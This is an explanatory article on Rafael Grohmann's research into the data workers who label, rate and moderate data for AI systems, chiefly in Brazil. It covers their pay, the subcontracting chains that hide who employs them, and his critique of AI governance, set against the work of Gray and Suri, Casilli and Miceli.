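# Rafael Grohmann on data workers and AI governance

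## What data workers do, and what Grohmann found in Brazil

Rafael Grohmann is a Brazilian media scholar who studies how digital platforms and artificial intelligence (AI) change work. Much of his research concerns data workers, the people who label, check and moderate the data behind AI systems. Most live in the Global South (the poorer countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia), while the companies that use their work are mostly based in richer countries. Grohmann argues that public debate about AI hides these workers, and that talk of AI "governance" (the rules and institutions that steer the technology) hides how unequal the participants are.

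Grohmann earned his doctorate in communication at the University of São Paulo and taught at Unisinos, in southern Brazil, according to an older University of Cambridge biography, *Rafael Grohmann*. Since 2023 he has lived in Canada, where he is assistant professor of media studies at the University of Toronto and founding editor of the journal *Platforms & Society*. He also directs DigiLabour, a research initiative that studies platforms, data and AI in sectors such as delivery and the media, as well as workers who set up their own associations, cooperatives and technologies.

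### The tasks, and who sells them

Data work is paid human work that produces, labels, checks or moderates data for AI systems and platforms. Developers need it because most such systems learn from examples. A face-recognition program learns where a mouth is from thousands of photographs in which people have marked it. A voice assistant improves when workers check its automatic transcripts against the recordings and correct the errors. Other workers rate adverts for search engines and social media companies, or decide whether a post shows violence or pornography and should be removed. *Microwork in Brazil* (2023), by Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli, describes a Brazilian woman who spent two days photographing her dog's droppings around the house so that robot vacuum cleaners could learn to avoid them. She took more than 250 pictures, at a few cents each.

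Workers also stand in for software that fails or does not yet exist. Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli (2024), in *Fabricar os dados* ("Making the data"), describe a French start-up that sold shops an automatic system for spotting theft on camera. Workers in Madagascar and Indonesia labeled its videos, some of them live from the shops. The workers had under a minute to flag a suspect, and the shop staff then received what looked like an automatic alert.

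Data workers now also rank chatbot answers. A worker sees a question with two answers from the same chatbot and marks the better one. Engineers use many such judgments to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent, and if A leads by two points, it is about 88 percent. The engineers adjust the reward model until these predicted chances fit the workers' actual choices as closely as possible. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the workers' preferences also shape replies to questions they never saw.

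Technology companies buy data work from platforms and from outsourcing firms. Platform workers open an account and work from home. Marketplaces such as Microworkers and Amazon Mechanical Turk offer anyone with an account a list of small tasks, many paying a few cents. Appen and Telus run longer projects. Applicants sit tests and sign a confidentiality agreement, and those who pass must complete a set number of hours or tasks at an hourly rate the platform sets. Researchers often call both kinds of platform work microwork, though *Microwork in Brazil* itself reports that Grohmann and the sociologist Ludmila Abílio want the field to move beyond the word, which can make the work sound menial and unskilled.

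An outsourcing firm employs data workers on site and sells their work to technology companies. Sama, a San Francisco company, paid Kenyans under two dollars an hour to label descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI, which wanted to make ChatGPT less toxic. Workers in an office at least have colleagues in the same room and a manager they can identify. Brazilian data workers seldom have either because, as Grohmann notes in *Labor-atories of Digital Economies* (2025), most data work in Brazil is done through platforms, whereas outsourcing firms play a larger part in Argentina.

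### Brazilians on Appen and Lionbridge

When Grohmann began his fieldwork, most research on data work concerned Mechanical Turk and the United States or Europe. From February to April 2020, he and Willian Fernandes Araújo, another Brazilian communication scholar, studied Brazilians who worked for Appen and for Lionbridge, a platform that Telus later absorbed. They reported the study in *O chão de fábrica (brasileiro) da inteligência artificial* ("The (Brazilian) factory floor of artificial intelligence"; Grohmann and Araújo, 2021). To find workers, they searched Brazilian blogs and YouTube channels for the names of platforms, then looked on LinkedIn for people who presented themselves as those companies' staff. Appen's page listed 776 Brazilians, more than any other nationality except Americans. They also observed and took part in the largest Facebook groups for workers on each platform,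 with about 4,000 and 1,000 members, and contacted WhatsApp groups. They interviewed 16 workers through messaging apps, and 15 others filled in a questionnaire.

The workers they met valued the flexible hours and the pay in dollars. Laura, 41, could earn while looking after her six-year-old son. Because the work rarely covered their needs, most regarded it as a sideline, even though many had no other job. Geraldo, 50, who worked in information technology, feared losing half his pay or his account if his answers were marked wrong. The rules changed often, sometimes without notice.

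To get in, applicants had to send a résumé in English and pass English-language tests on each project's guidelines, and rejection was a common topic in the Facebook groups. Appen made workers report their own hours and then sometimes disputed the figures. Daiana, a 25-year-old dentistry student, said it was so difficult to prove the company wrong that she occasionally accepted its count for fear of not being paid at all. A man in one group said a colleague had sent screenshots of his finished work, but the platform refused them and removed him from the project.

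The software caused further losses. Tarcila, a law student, had to assess 30 adverts in an app that sometimes showed only 15. Another woman could not rate adverts for days because of a bug, and then received an automatic message saying she had missed her weekly quota. A fellow worker told her she could get around the bug by uninstalling the Facebook app every day and installing an older version, which he posted in the group. The platform's manuals contained no such advice. Grohmann and Araújo take such exchanges as evidence that workers build technical knowledge together and act on it, even without a formal organization.

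Workers in the same groups were also rivals. They quarreled over whether it was acceptable to use Google Translate for English-language tasks. Marta, a doctoral student, complained about people who saw easy money and handed in poor work, while Tarcila was willing to try a project for German speakers without knowing German. One man complained that the support group he had joined had turned out to be a court. Grohmann and Araújo borrow the term "entrepreneurial solidarities" from the researchers Cheryll Soriano and Jason Cabañes to describe how people help one another while competing for the same projects. The term fits these groups, where sharing tips is not always a step toward forming a union.

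Few of the online conversations mentioned AI. Workers spoke of rating, sorting and correcting things, and Grohmann and Araújo conclude that many did not see themselves as part of the AI industry. One joked that he told people he was improving an "ultra-secret" artificial intelligence. But Daiana said she had always known that she was training companies' algorithms, because the platforms told her so. The lack of talk about AI therefore reflects what workers found worth discussing as much as what they knew.

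### What the fees cost, and how far the study reaches

Daiana also said that Appen paid her through the payment service Payoneer, which took 3 dollars for each withdrawal, so she rarely withdrew her earnings. For Lionbridge she used another service, Husky, which charged 3.5 percent, because a Brazilian bank could charge up to 25 dollars to receive a payment from abroad.

The fullest wage figures come from another study, a 2023 survey of 477 Brazilians on Microworkers by Viana Braz and colleagues. Respondents earned an average of 1.80 dollars an hour, did fifteen and a half hours of paid work a week and made 112.05 dollars a month on platforms. At that rate, it takes an hour and forty minutes to earn the 3-dollar fee for one withdrawal. Four withdrawals a month would cost 12 dollars, more than a tenth of the month's platform income. A 25-dollar bank charge would take almost fourteen hours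 to earn, close to an average week of paid work.

The two fees apply to different payment routes, so they should not be added together. Both figures come from one interviewee in 2020, while the wage figure comes from a different platform three years later, and Appen or Lionbridge may have paid better. The calculation gives only a rough sense of scale, but it shows why the workers' groups regularly discussed a charge that a salaried professional would hardly notice.

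By international standards, 1.80 dollars is low. An International Labour Organization survey of workers in 75 countries, published in 2018, found that workers on such platforms earned an average of 4.70 dollars an hour in North America and 1.33 in Africa. A third of the Brazilians in the 2023 survey had no other paid work, and two thirds needed to earn a minimum amount on platforms to pay their bills.

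Grohmann and Araújo call their research exploratory. Its sample of 31 people who agreed to answer questions cannot show how common these problems are. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, consider this and similar Brazilian studies insightful but too small for broader comparison. The study also began recruiting in Facebook groups, so it may overstate how much workers help one another. Only 22 percent of the workers in the Microworkers survey took part in discussion groups, and if the proportion on Appen was similar, the study drew on a more sociable minority.

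The larger survey supports the smaller study's finding that workers are treated arbitrarily. Of those who had tasks rejected, and so went unpaid for them, 67.6 percent said they received no explanation. The survey cannot settle Grohmann and Araújo's wider conclusion that such platforms practice a colonialism through AI. Because that claim is about relations between countries, interviews in one country can illustrate it but not establish it.

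### Click farms and informal work

Grohmann's later fieldwork examined click farms, platforms that pay people to like, follow and comment on social media accounts to make clients look popular. Grohmann, Aquino and colleagues (2022), in *Click farm platforms*, studied them in Brazil and Colombia by interviewing people and observing WhatsApp groups, Facebook groups and YouTube channels. The Brazilian click farms operate entirely in Portuguese and look for workers in small and medium-sized cities. Grohmann reports that most of the workers are women, who often fit the tasks around housework and caring for relatives. Many go on to resell followers, bots and ready-made Instagram accounts. This trade resembles the door-to-door cosmetics sales from which millions of Brazilian women already earned money in the 1990s.

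Grohmann's interpretation centers on informal work, meaning work without a contract or social protection, which about 40 percent of Brazilian workers do. Brazilians use the word *viração*, roughly "hustling", for a working life spent moving between formal jobs, odd jobs and family businesses, and sometimes between legal and illegal work. Grohmann argues that platforms built a business on insecurity these workers already faced. He therefore finds the phrase "gig economy" parochial, because it treats as new something that had long been normal for most of the world's workers.

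Researchers disagree about whether click farming counts as data work. Grohmann calls these women data workers. Viana Braz and colleagues list clickwork separately from work that feeds AI, but two of them, Tubaro and Casilli, have since argued that fake likes and follows also train recommendation algorithms. The broader definition suits Grohmann's interest in how people live, since the same person may label images in the morning and sell followers at night. It is less useful for working out what human labor went into a given AI product.

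Women are also prominent outside click farms. They made up 63.9 percent of the Microworkers sample and earned slightly more than the men, partly because they logged in more often and worked at better-paid hours. Two earlier studies of Brazilians on Mechanical Turk, with 52 and 149 participants, had found mostly men. The mix of men and women evidently varies with the platform, and none of these samples represents Brazilian data workers as a whole.

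### Data work in 2026

The fullest recent account from a neighboring country is *Platform Extractivism*, a book by the sociologist Julián Posada that draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them Venezuelans. An excerpt, *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), follows a couple and their two children who came home from Colombia during the Covid-19 pandemic with no income. The son, then 13, opened an account on the platform Hive and labeled pictures of roads on an old school computer until he earned 18 cents. Soon the whole family was working. They earned 20 dollars on their best day, in December 2020. Within months the well-paid tasks had disappeared, and by the summer of 2021 the family could no longer earn the 5 dollars a week that Hive required before paying out.

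Brazil's case is milder than Venezuela's. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares the two countries and finds that data work in Brazil supplements the income of one disadvantaged group, people who have computers and digital skills but are partly excluded from the formal labor market. In Venezuela, AI producers draw on the deprivation of the whole country.

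Posada's book is new, but he met this family before ChatGPT existed, and the work has changed since. Hendrix (2026) writes in the introduction to an interview with him, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that gig-style terms are now spreading "even to doctors and lawyers". Mushro (2025) writes in *From Double to Triple Burden* that platforms advertise for "tutors" and "trainers", and keep the better-paid tasks, such as writing out chains of reasoning, for people with credentials or company ties. Reliable numbers remain scarce. Cunyan Ma, a student who has built an online map linking technology companies and their intermediaries to data workers, told Brown University that most of what people know about these workers comes from anecdotal reports (*Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI*, 2026).

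A strong objection is that none of this will matter for long, because AI will soon do the labeling itself. Current models transcribe speech, translate text and sort images, all tasks that Grohmann and Araújo listed in 2020, and one model can rank another's answers. Mushro writes that developers now want smaller sets of better data, and that low-skilled tasks have become scarce as a result. She has ties to Sapien AI, a data company, and surveyed only 30 annotators, so hers is an informed insider's view, not a measurement. The Venezuelan family's story gives the objection little support. There were still tasks to do in 2021, but the pay for them had fallen sharply, and Posada does not attribute the drop to automation.

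Still, the objection confuses demand for human judgment with the livelihoods of particular people. So far, demand has tended to shift from one kind of task to another. Image labeling for self-driving cars gave way to work on language models, which need examples in Portuguese and other languages, and professionals are now checking work that an untrained rater could not assess. This may not continue, and a survey taken at one time, like the Brazilian one in 2023, cannot show whether total demand is rising or falling. But even if it does continue, a woman who labels supermarket products will not get the work of a lawyer who reviews contracts. The industry could survive while many of the people Grohmann studied lose their income from it.

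If they do, they will have little protection, because few have a contract that would entitle them to notice or severance pay. Platforms already drop workers this way. Claudia, a 38-year-old Brazilian who spoke to Viana Braz and colleagues, was cut off from her project during the pandemic. She wrote several emails to ask why and never got a reply.

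## How Grohmann says AI debates leave these workers out

Grohmann and Araújo argue that the usual accounts of AI credit computing power for its progress and leave out the people who make the data. Data companies market themselves in similar terms. Appen's slogan promised that AI would improve the world, and the platforms advertise their training data as the work of "qualified professionals", though the worker may be a dentistry student rating adverts in front of the television. Software could in theory do some of these tasks, but companies give them to people because people are cheaper or quicker, so what looks like a technical achievement is partly a decision about cost and speed.

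The omission also matters for the technology, because workers make judgments when they label data. In a 2024 interview with Ana Flávia Marques da Silva for the journal of ALAIC, a Latin American association of communication researchers, Grohmann asks how a worker should tag the *Mona Lisa* for an AI system. "Woman", "portrait" and "famous painting" are all correct. The system learns whichever one the worker picks, so an auditor who looks for bias only in the algorithm will miss part of the cause.

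Grohmann nonetheless dislikes the phrases "hidden work" and "ghost work". He told Marques da Silva that they do not start from the workers' perspective and can reflect a Eurocentric view, since most of these workers live outside the rich countries. The people who do the work can see it. On this account, companies and commentators make it invisible to others, sometimes with the workers' help. When asked how their tasks contributed to AI, the Brazilians on Appen and Lionbridge mostly talked about improving algorithms and helping users, and Grohmann and Araújo think such answers also make the workers less visible.

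### From ByteDance to a WhatsApp group

Subcontracting also hides who is responsible for the workers. Grohmann gives the example of TikTok. He says its Chinese owner, ByteDance, outsourced transcription to a Pakistani company, which subcontracted Brazilians at $0.70 an hour. The original report, The Intercept's *Brazilian Workers Paid Equivalent of 70 Cents an Hour to Transcribe TikToks* (2021), describes a longer chain of subcontracting and a more unusual pay arrangement.

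Managers promised transcribers 14 dollars per hour of audio, which worked out to about 70 cents per hour of work. The clips averaged about three seconds, so an hour of audio contained some 1,200 of them, which took 20 hours to transcribe at a minute each. The 14-dollar rate applied only to people who finished at least 300 clips a day, or about five hours' work. Managers promised slower workers 10 dollars per hour of audio, or about 50 cents per hour of work. The best-paid transcriber in March 2021 earned about 72 dollars for at least 100 hours' work, when Brazil's monthly minimum wage was about 200 dollars. Felipe, who had been unemployed, left within a week and received nothing.

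ByteDance had no contract with any of them. Izhar Roghani, co-founder of the Pakistani company Transcribe Guru, told The Intercept that his firm did not have one either. It had received the work from another Pakistani company, Little Walto Technologies, which had no website. Roghani said he could not show that contract because it was confidential. Under him, Brazilian managers recruited workers through Facebook and WhatsApp. Grohmann has described these managers as a Brazilian agency, but Roghani said he had no formal contract with them: "We work on trust." One manager told the transcribers that the money had shrunk a good deal by the time it reached Brazil.

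Alessandra Zanotto, an Italian teacher living in Brazil, was owed about 130 dollars for transcribing more than 5,000 Italian clips. To try to get paid, she wrote to the managers and complained to Brazil's labor prosecutors, who decided the case was outside their remit and passed it to the labor ministry. She then emailed every ByteDance address she could find and never heard back. Roghani said the client had rejected most of that month's work as poor and that he had stopped paying out of his own pocket. ByteDance's Brazilian office referred reporters to its American one, which did not answer them.

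ByteDance was hardly a distant client, since the transcribers worked in an app whose login page reserved it for "ByteDancers" and related teams. That makes it harder for the company to argue, as a client reasonably might, that it cannot police every tier of its suppliers, though it could still say that it may refuse bad work. It is still unknown how much ByteDance paid, who kept the difference between that and the transcribers' pay, and whether anyone at the company knew what the transcribers earned.

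The larger platforms create a similar distance in more orderly ways. The Intercept Brasil's *How the artificial intelligence industry profits from an unprotected digital working class* describes Appen projects that run under codenames, with confidentiality rules that forbid workers to discuss them in outside groups. OneForma, another platform, makes workers give up the right to collective legal action. Renan Kalil, a Brazilian labor prosecutor, points out that the worker, the platform and the client may be in three different countries, and that prosecutors struggle to reach companies with no representative in Brazil. Grohmann compares the situation with a car factory, where a man who made only wheels still knew he was helping to make cars, while a data worker may have no idea what their work will be used for.

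### Unequal countries, unequal work

Grohmann and Araújo argue that the AI industry builds on inequalities that existed before it, and they reject the idea that the internet has created one worldwide pool of interchangeable workers. At the time of their study, Amazon Mechanical Turk paid Americans and Indians in money but Brazilians in credit at Amazon's store. They see the older inequalities as the reason developers of self-driving cars need Venezuelans and so many content moderators are Filipino. They conclude that findings about American workers cannot simply be applied to Brazilian ones.

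On the TikTok project, however, pay depended on the language a worker could offer. Managers promised the Italian group 32 dollars per hour of audio, more than twice the Portuguese rate, though Zanotto lived in Brazil like the others. Her country of residence still affected what the money was worth and whether any authority would help her collect it.

Grohmann uses dependency theory to explain such patterns. Ruy Mauro Marini, Theotonio dos Santos, Vânia Bambirra and other Latin American Marxists developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s. They argued that rich and poor countries had developed together, with the poorer economies organized to supply the richer, so a country could build factories and still remain subordinate. They were responding to many economists' assumption that poor countries were at an earlier stage of the same development rich countries had gone through.

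The two of their concepts that matter most to him are unequal exchange and super-exploitation. Unequal exchange means that the poorer country gives up more labor in trade than it gets back. If a transcriber earns 70 cents an hour and an engineer in California charges 70 dollars, the transcriber's country must supply a hundred hours of transcription to buy one hour of engineering. Super-exploitation is Marini's term for paying workers less than they need to sustain themselves and their families, or getting more out of them through longer hours and a faster pace. Marini connected the two concepts by arguing that employers in a dependent country lose value through unequal exchange and make up the loss by super-exploiting their workers.

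The TikTok figures fit the idea of super-exploitation fairly well, since even the higher of the two Portuguese rates was about three quarters of the minimum wage. They cannot establish unequal exchange, because that would require knowing the price at every tier of the chain, and only the price at the bottom is public. A gap in pay would not establish it either, because an economist of another school could attribute much of the gap to differences in productivity, living costs or the number of people willing to do the job.

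Grohmann concedes that researchers still lack a clear view of how data workers fit into AI value chains, the linked firms, workers and infrastructure behind an AI product. There is no single AI industry to map, since carmakers, hospitals and media companies all use the technology. Layers of intermediaries stand between these organizations and the workers, and other firms own the data centers and undersea cables. Very little research covers Brazilians who work for Chinese companies, so he relies on journalists for the TikTok case. In 2024 he said he was starting a study of AI production networks across 12 countries. For now, dependency theory helps him decide what to study, but much of that research remains to be done.

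Grohmann also criticizes other researchers for often calling workers "dependent" on a platform without saying what they mean. He wants them to connect the dependence of a worker who cannot afford to lose an Appen account with that of a country that cannot run its public services without foreign servers. He includes environmental effects, such as data centers' water use in Chile.

Grohmann has changed his term for the whole relationship. In 2021 he and Araújo wrote of "colonialism through AI", drawing on scholars who regard the extraction of data as a continuation of colonial rule. In *Critical data studies with Latin America*, Valente and Grohmann (2024) set out to go beyond that framework. In the interview of the same year, he objected to the assumption, common in English-language research, that any discussion of Latin America and technology must be about data colonialism. He argued that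 the region had other traditions, including dependency theory. In 2025 he wrote that he preferred to speak of imperialism.

The change is smaller than it sounds. Grohmann stated the preference while discussing academic life, where universities in rich countries produce the concepts and expect everyone else to apply them. He called the two frameworks complementary and was still using both words in 2026. But "imperialism" fits better with dependency theory, which tried to explain why countries remained subordinate long after independence. It also fits a chain that runs from China through Pakistan to Brazil without passing through a former colonial power.

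### The table and the seats

Grohmann objects to the word "governance", which he calls "a fake word to name real politics". He makes this criticism in *Sovereignty* (Grohmann, 2026), part of a series of interviews that the AI Now Institute, an American research organization, and two partners released in February 2026 ahead of an international AI summit in India. He says people picture governance as a table where workers and governments each have a seat and everyone has a voice. In his view, some participants have far more voice than others, and the polite word covers up a conflict between classes.

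In Brazil, data workers were left out of the discussion entirely, not just given less of a say than others. According to The Intercept Brasil, the government that took office in 2023 set up a group of ministries and labor bodies to discuss platform work. The group met 12 times and talked about delivery riders and drivers, but never about data workers. The AI bill before the Senate did not mention them either. It is therefore unclear from this case what would have happened if they had been included.

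Grohmann raised a case in 2025 that tests his claim better. Hollywood's writers and actors won rules on the use of AI in 2023 after a long strike. Brazilian voice actors face the same technology with much less bargaining power, and he expects them to fare worse. If he is right, what people gain in negotiations depends on what they can do outside them. The example also counts against the word "fake", because the Hollywood agreement placed real limits on employers. Grohmann himself uses "govern" favorably when workers are the ones struggling to do it.

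He makes a similar argument about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. He says that in the 1970s sovereignty was one of the opposites of dependency. In the past decade, governments in Brazil and the European Union revived the idea as a defense against the large platforms. The platforms then began to sell sovereignty themselves, which Grohmann calls "sovereignty as a service". A company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Alphabet installs a cloud service inside a country and tells the government that the country is now sovereign because the data centers are on its territory, but the company still owns them.

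A government short of money may still have good reason to buy from a supplier. Local data centers can bring records within reach of its courts, and building its own might take years. But buying leaves the supplier in control of prices and upgrades, the sort of dependence that sovereignty once meant avoiding. Neither buying nor building settles what happens to workers. A state could own every server in the country and still buy its data labels from the cheapest bidder, which is one reason Grohmann prefers a "popular" version of sovereignty built by communities.

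### Does the criticism extend to AI ethics and AI safety?

Grohmann explicitly criticizes technology companies, governments, academics in rich countries and the stories commonly told about AI. In the 2024 and 2026 interviews, he does not discuss AI ethics as a field or AI safety, the research that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, so it would be an inference to say that he accuses safety researchers of ignoring data workers. Scholars close to him have argued more directly that AI ethics leaves these workers out.

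One of them is Posada, whose interviews with Venezuelan data workers came up earlier. In his essay *Why AI Needs Ethics from Below*, he argues that scholars keep asking how to "align" AI with human values without asking the outsourced workers who help to make it. In his best example, workers had to label objects in pictures of people's homes. The pictures seemed to have been taken from floor level, and some showed people naked. Workers on the platform's forum wondered whether the residents had agreed to strangers looking at them, until a moderator told them to stop discussing the project in public. Another set of instructions, for a major technology company, advised anyone worried about illegal content to "drop your morals at the door".

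These workers had noticed a privacy problem that an ethics board would want to know about, but the platform's rules kept them from reporting it. This is a stronger argument than the general plea for inclusion because it gives even an indifferent company a reason to listen, though it does not show that consulting workers would change a product. Posada also argues, on moral grounds, that nobody can call an AI system fair if the people who built it lack fair working conditions. That argument would hold even if the workers had noticed nothing.

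Cole, Cant and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field more broadly in *Politics by Automatic Means?* They searched an academic database for "AI ethics" and found 2,922 publications. Adding "work" to the search reduced the list to 1,321, of which 309 were in the social sciences. Only 58 of those 309, fewer than one in five, discussed ethics in relation to work and employment. They conclude that the debate treats people as citizens and consumers but does not extend to the workplace.

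The count is less damning than it first appears. It leaves out computer science, where researchers publish many studies of data labeling. Cole and colleagues also focus mainly on AI that employers use on their staff, such as in hiring or surveillance, so their figures provide little information about the people who label data. In their own comparison, three of the four sets of principles refer to work. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, affirms international labor rights, and UNESCO asks governments to monitor AI's effects on them. But the principles still contain very little about workers like TikTok's transcribers.

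Cole and colleagues come closer to criticizing safety research when they warn that worry about a future superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. They supported this with the claim that systems such as GPT-3 had "near-zero general applicability", which later models have made outdated. The point about limited attention doesn't depend on that claim, but it has become harder to argue that the future risks are too remote to study.

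Sama's work on chatbot filters for OpenAI allows a more direct test of the inference. A program learns from the Kenyan workers' labels to recognize violent or abusive text, and developers can use it to screen a chatbot's training data and output. The safety feature depended on distressing, badly paid work done through an outsourcing firm, while OpenAI got the credit. The case closely fits two steps of Grohmann's argument. Brazilians do related work for Meta. The Intercept Brasil's *O chão de fábrica da IA*, a series named after Grohmann and Araújo's article, describes a woman from São Paulo who checked Facebook posts about floods, for about nine cents each, to help train a system for detecting disinformation.

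Grohmann's criticism fits safety researchers less well. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, write about the risk of a global catastrophe caused by AI, and data workers are a substantial part of their argument. They propose that governments in the Global South raise the minimum wage for data labeling and require psychological support. Their main reason, which would probably irritate Grohmann, is that more expensive labeling would raise the cost of building advanced AI and so might slow its development. They mention the benefit to workers as an addition. They also admit that the leading companies may just pay the higher price.

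Abungu and colleagues also note that some developers have disclosed which workers they used. OpenAI hired 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI for an important study of training on human preferences, and Anthropic used Mechanical Turk workers based in the United States for a similar one. So the labor behind safer chatbots is not all secret or all done in poor countries. But they agree with Grohmann about whose decisions experts take seriously, since most work on governing catastrophic risk deals with the United States, China and Europe.

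Defenders of the ethics field can also point to practical efforts. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, has published sourcing guidelines that ask buyers of data work to pay at least a local living wage. Some firms practice "impact sourcing", deliberately hiring people from poor communities for outsourced digital work. Grohmann takes part in one such effort himself. He works with Fairwork, a research network that scores platforms on pay, contracts and other conditions and has begun to assess outsourcing firms.

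These efforts are a better answer to the charge of silence than to the charge of powerlessness. Sama presented itself as an impact-sourcing company and gave its staff the formal jobs that Felipe lacked, but their pay was still low. Fairwork can embarrass a platform but cannot fine it, and Grohmann said in 2024 that Latin America had the worst scores in the world for decent platform work. Cole and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, which concluded that ethical guidelines mostly do not change what developers do. One reason may be that few are binding. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch listed 173 sets of principles for automated systems, of which eight were binding agreements.

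## How his argument compares with Gray and Suri, Casilli, and Miceli

Grohmann shares much of his argument with Gray and Suri, Casilli, and Miceli, who reached it from other places. They disagree about why data workers go unseen, and each explanation leads to a different remedy.

### Ghost work

Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019) gave the subject its best-known name, "ghost work", which they use for human work that customers believe software is doing. Gray, an anthropologist, and Suri, a computer scientist, both worked at Microsoft's research division. *The Ghost Workers in the Machine* (2021), Jacobin's review of the book, gives the example of Uber's checks on its drivers. At random moments the app asks a driver for a new photo, which face-recognition software compares with the one on file. If the driver has shaved off a beard and the software cannot confirm a match, a paid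 worker elsewhere compares the two photos without the passenger knowing.

Gray and Suri argue that automation keeps producing such work because, as software takes over one task, companies attempt others that it cannot yet do reliably and hire people to do them. The journalist Karen Hao, writing about their book, described workers who train algorithms until they have "automated their own jobs away". Gray and Suri, however, expect new tasks to replace the old ones.

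Gray and Suri interviewed and surveyed people in the United States and India who worked through Mechanical Turk, Microsoft's internal platform UHRS, the sales-research company LeadGenius and the subtitling service Amara. Workers valued the flexible hours, lost pay when platforms rejected their work or closed their accounts, and helped one another find decent tasks, much as Grohmann and Araújo found in Brazil. Gray and Suri want workers to be able to carry their ratings from one platform to another, and to have healthcare, paid leave and training that do not depend on a single employer. These reforms would make the work safer but would mostly leave companies in control of the technology, and Grohmann wants to change that too.

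He has two criticisms of this kind of research. The first, which he also makes in his Brazilian study, is that the field focuses on Mechanical Turk and the Global North. In *Beyond Mechanical Turk*, Grohmann and Fernandes Araújo (2021) respond to this focus by denying that there is any "digital labour universalism". The criticism applies only partly to Gray and Suri, who did much of their fieldwork in India and studied three platforms besides Mechanical Turk. The sociologist Antonio Casilli describes the limit more precisely in *‘End-to-end’ ethical artificial intelligence*. Researchers who study English-language platforms will naturally find workers in former British colonies such as India, or in places the United States once dominated, such as the Philippines, but will miss people who work in Portuguese, Spanish or French.

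Some findings hold across countries, however. Moreschi, Pereira and Cozman surveyed 149 Brazilians on Mechanical Turk and found poor working conditions, as earlier studies of Americans and Indians had.

In 2025, Grohmann also warned against dehumanizing workers by treating them as mere "ghosts" of the digital economy. He was writing about click farms and paid disinformation, and he cited the researcher Noopur Raval, not Gray and Suri. In *Interrupting Invisibility in a Global World* (2021), Raval grants that the idea of invisible work has helped people understand what such work is worth. But according to Avle and Fox's summary in *Tech Labor*, she also asks whose labor goes unseen and whom the talk of invisibility serves.

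The charge that the book dehumanizes workers is unfair. Gray and Suri's term describes the work, not the person, and in their subtitle they blame Silicon Valley for building "a new global underclass". They also write at length about how workers organize their days and help one another. Still, "ghost work" easily turns into the "ghost workers" of Jacobin's headline, and the metaphor describes the work as the customer sees it, as Grohmann has complained. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, keep the term and also take up Raval's question. They conclude that visibility is not enough unless workers also gain better pay and a part in decisions. The Uber case supports their conclusion, because a passenger who found out about the photo checker could do very little with the knowledge.

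### Casilli and the unnoticed part of every job

Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that every job has a part that others notice and a part that they do not, so he does not divide jobs into visible and invisible ones. A lawyer, for example, appears before a judge but also puts evidence into files. Casilli takes the phrase "inconspicuous production" from the legal scholar Jethro Lieberman, who in 1970 reversed Thorstein Veblen's "conspicuous consumption", the buying of things to display status. Lieberman expected machines to take over the routine, unnoticed tasks. Casilli thinks companies automate the tasks they can easily see and describe, while the remaining work becomes even less noticeable and often goes unpaid.

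This allows Casilli to treat the users of platforms as workers too. A website may ask visitors to prove they are human by identifying objects in photographs, and Google can use their answers to improve image recognition or self-driving cars. The visitors aren't paid and seldom think of it as work. Casilli compares them to the housewives whom feminist writers defended in the 1970s. The economy relied on the housewives' unpaid labor, but people called it love. He also draws on the media theorist Dallas Smythe, who argued that television audiences work for advertisers by watching.

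The comparison helps explain where companies get free training data, but it groups together people in very different positions. Someone who refuses the photo test loses access to a web page, while someone who refuses a labeling task may lose the week's income. Casilli's fieldwork also concerns people who work for pay, so his claim about users depends on the comparison. Grohmann co-edited the handbook that includes the chapter, but his own research focuses on people who need the money.

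Casilli doubts that AI will ever do without this labor. One of his reasons was that machines struggle with common-sense questions, such as how many feet fit in a shoe, but chatbots now answer those easily. His other reason is that models learn from the past and need new data as society changes. This is more likely to remain true, though it leaves open how many people companies will need and what they will pay them.

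Casilli criticizes AI ethics more bluntly than Grohmann does. He says technology companies help write ethical guidelines, and ethicists then turn the principles into technical fixes for biased software. Because the guidelines rarely explain who will enforce them, companies can appear responsible while lawmakers put off binding rules. He cites a review of 169 ethics documents, only 39 of which included practical tools such as checklists, with no outside auditing. He also quotes Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, who says companies fund weak critics who "frame issues of tech power and dominance as abstract governance questions". Grohmann makes almost the same complaint about the word "governance".

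This evidence shows weak enforcement more clearly than it shows motive. A company might support a guideline to prevent a law, or because its staff worry about bias, and the document could look the same either way. Casilli is also a little inconsistent about geography, since he lists India among the places that produce guidelines and then says the Global South is absent.

He proposes judging AI by how companies make it as well as by how it affects its users. He points out that a shoe manufacturer does not discriminate among customers as biased software can, but to be ethical it must also treat its workers decently and limit the damage to the environment. The equivalent for AI, which he calls "end-to-end" ethics, would cover data workers as well as the minerals and energy that AI consumes. Grohmann is similarly interested in data centers and their water use, though he gives more attention to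 which countries bear the burden.

### How many workers?

In August 2026, Casilli said in Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South* that there were probably 160 million of these workers in 2021 and that the number had grown since. His team has studied more than 4,000 of them in over 30 countries through surveys, interviews and observation. In Madagascar, they found a company that paid people in rice, sugar and beans, with a chart at the entrance showing how much food each level of performance earned. Casilli also said that such workers "are not invisible" and that companies hide them on purpose, which brings him close to Grohmann's view.

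The 160 million figure warrants more caution than the fieldwork. Casilli compared it with a 2023 World Bank estimate, which ranges from well over 100 million to more than 400 million, or between 4 and 12 percent of the world's workforce. He called the range vague and said he was suspicious of it. The World Bank counted people who do paid tasks online, and not all of those tasks feed AI systems. Yet in the trailer for *In the Belly of AI*, a documentary that Casilli co-wrote, Miceli presents the same range as the number of data workers.

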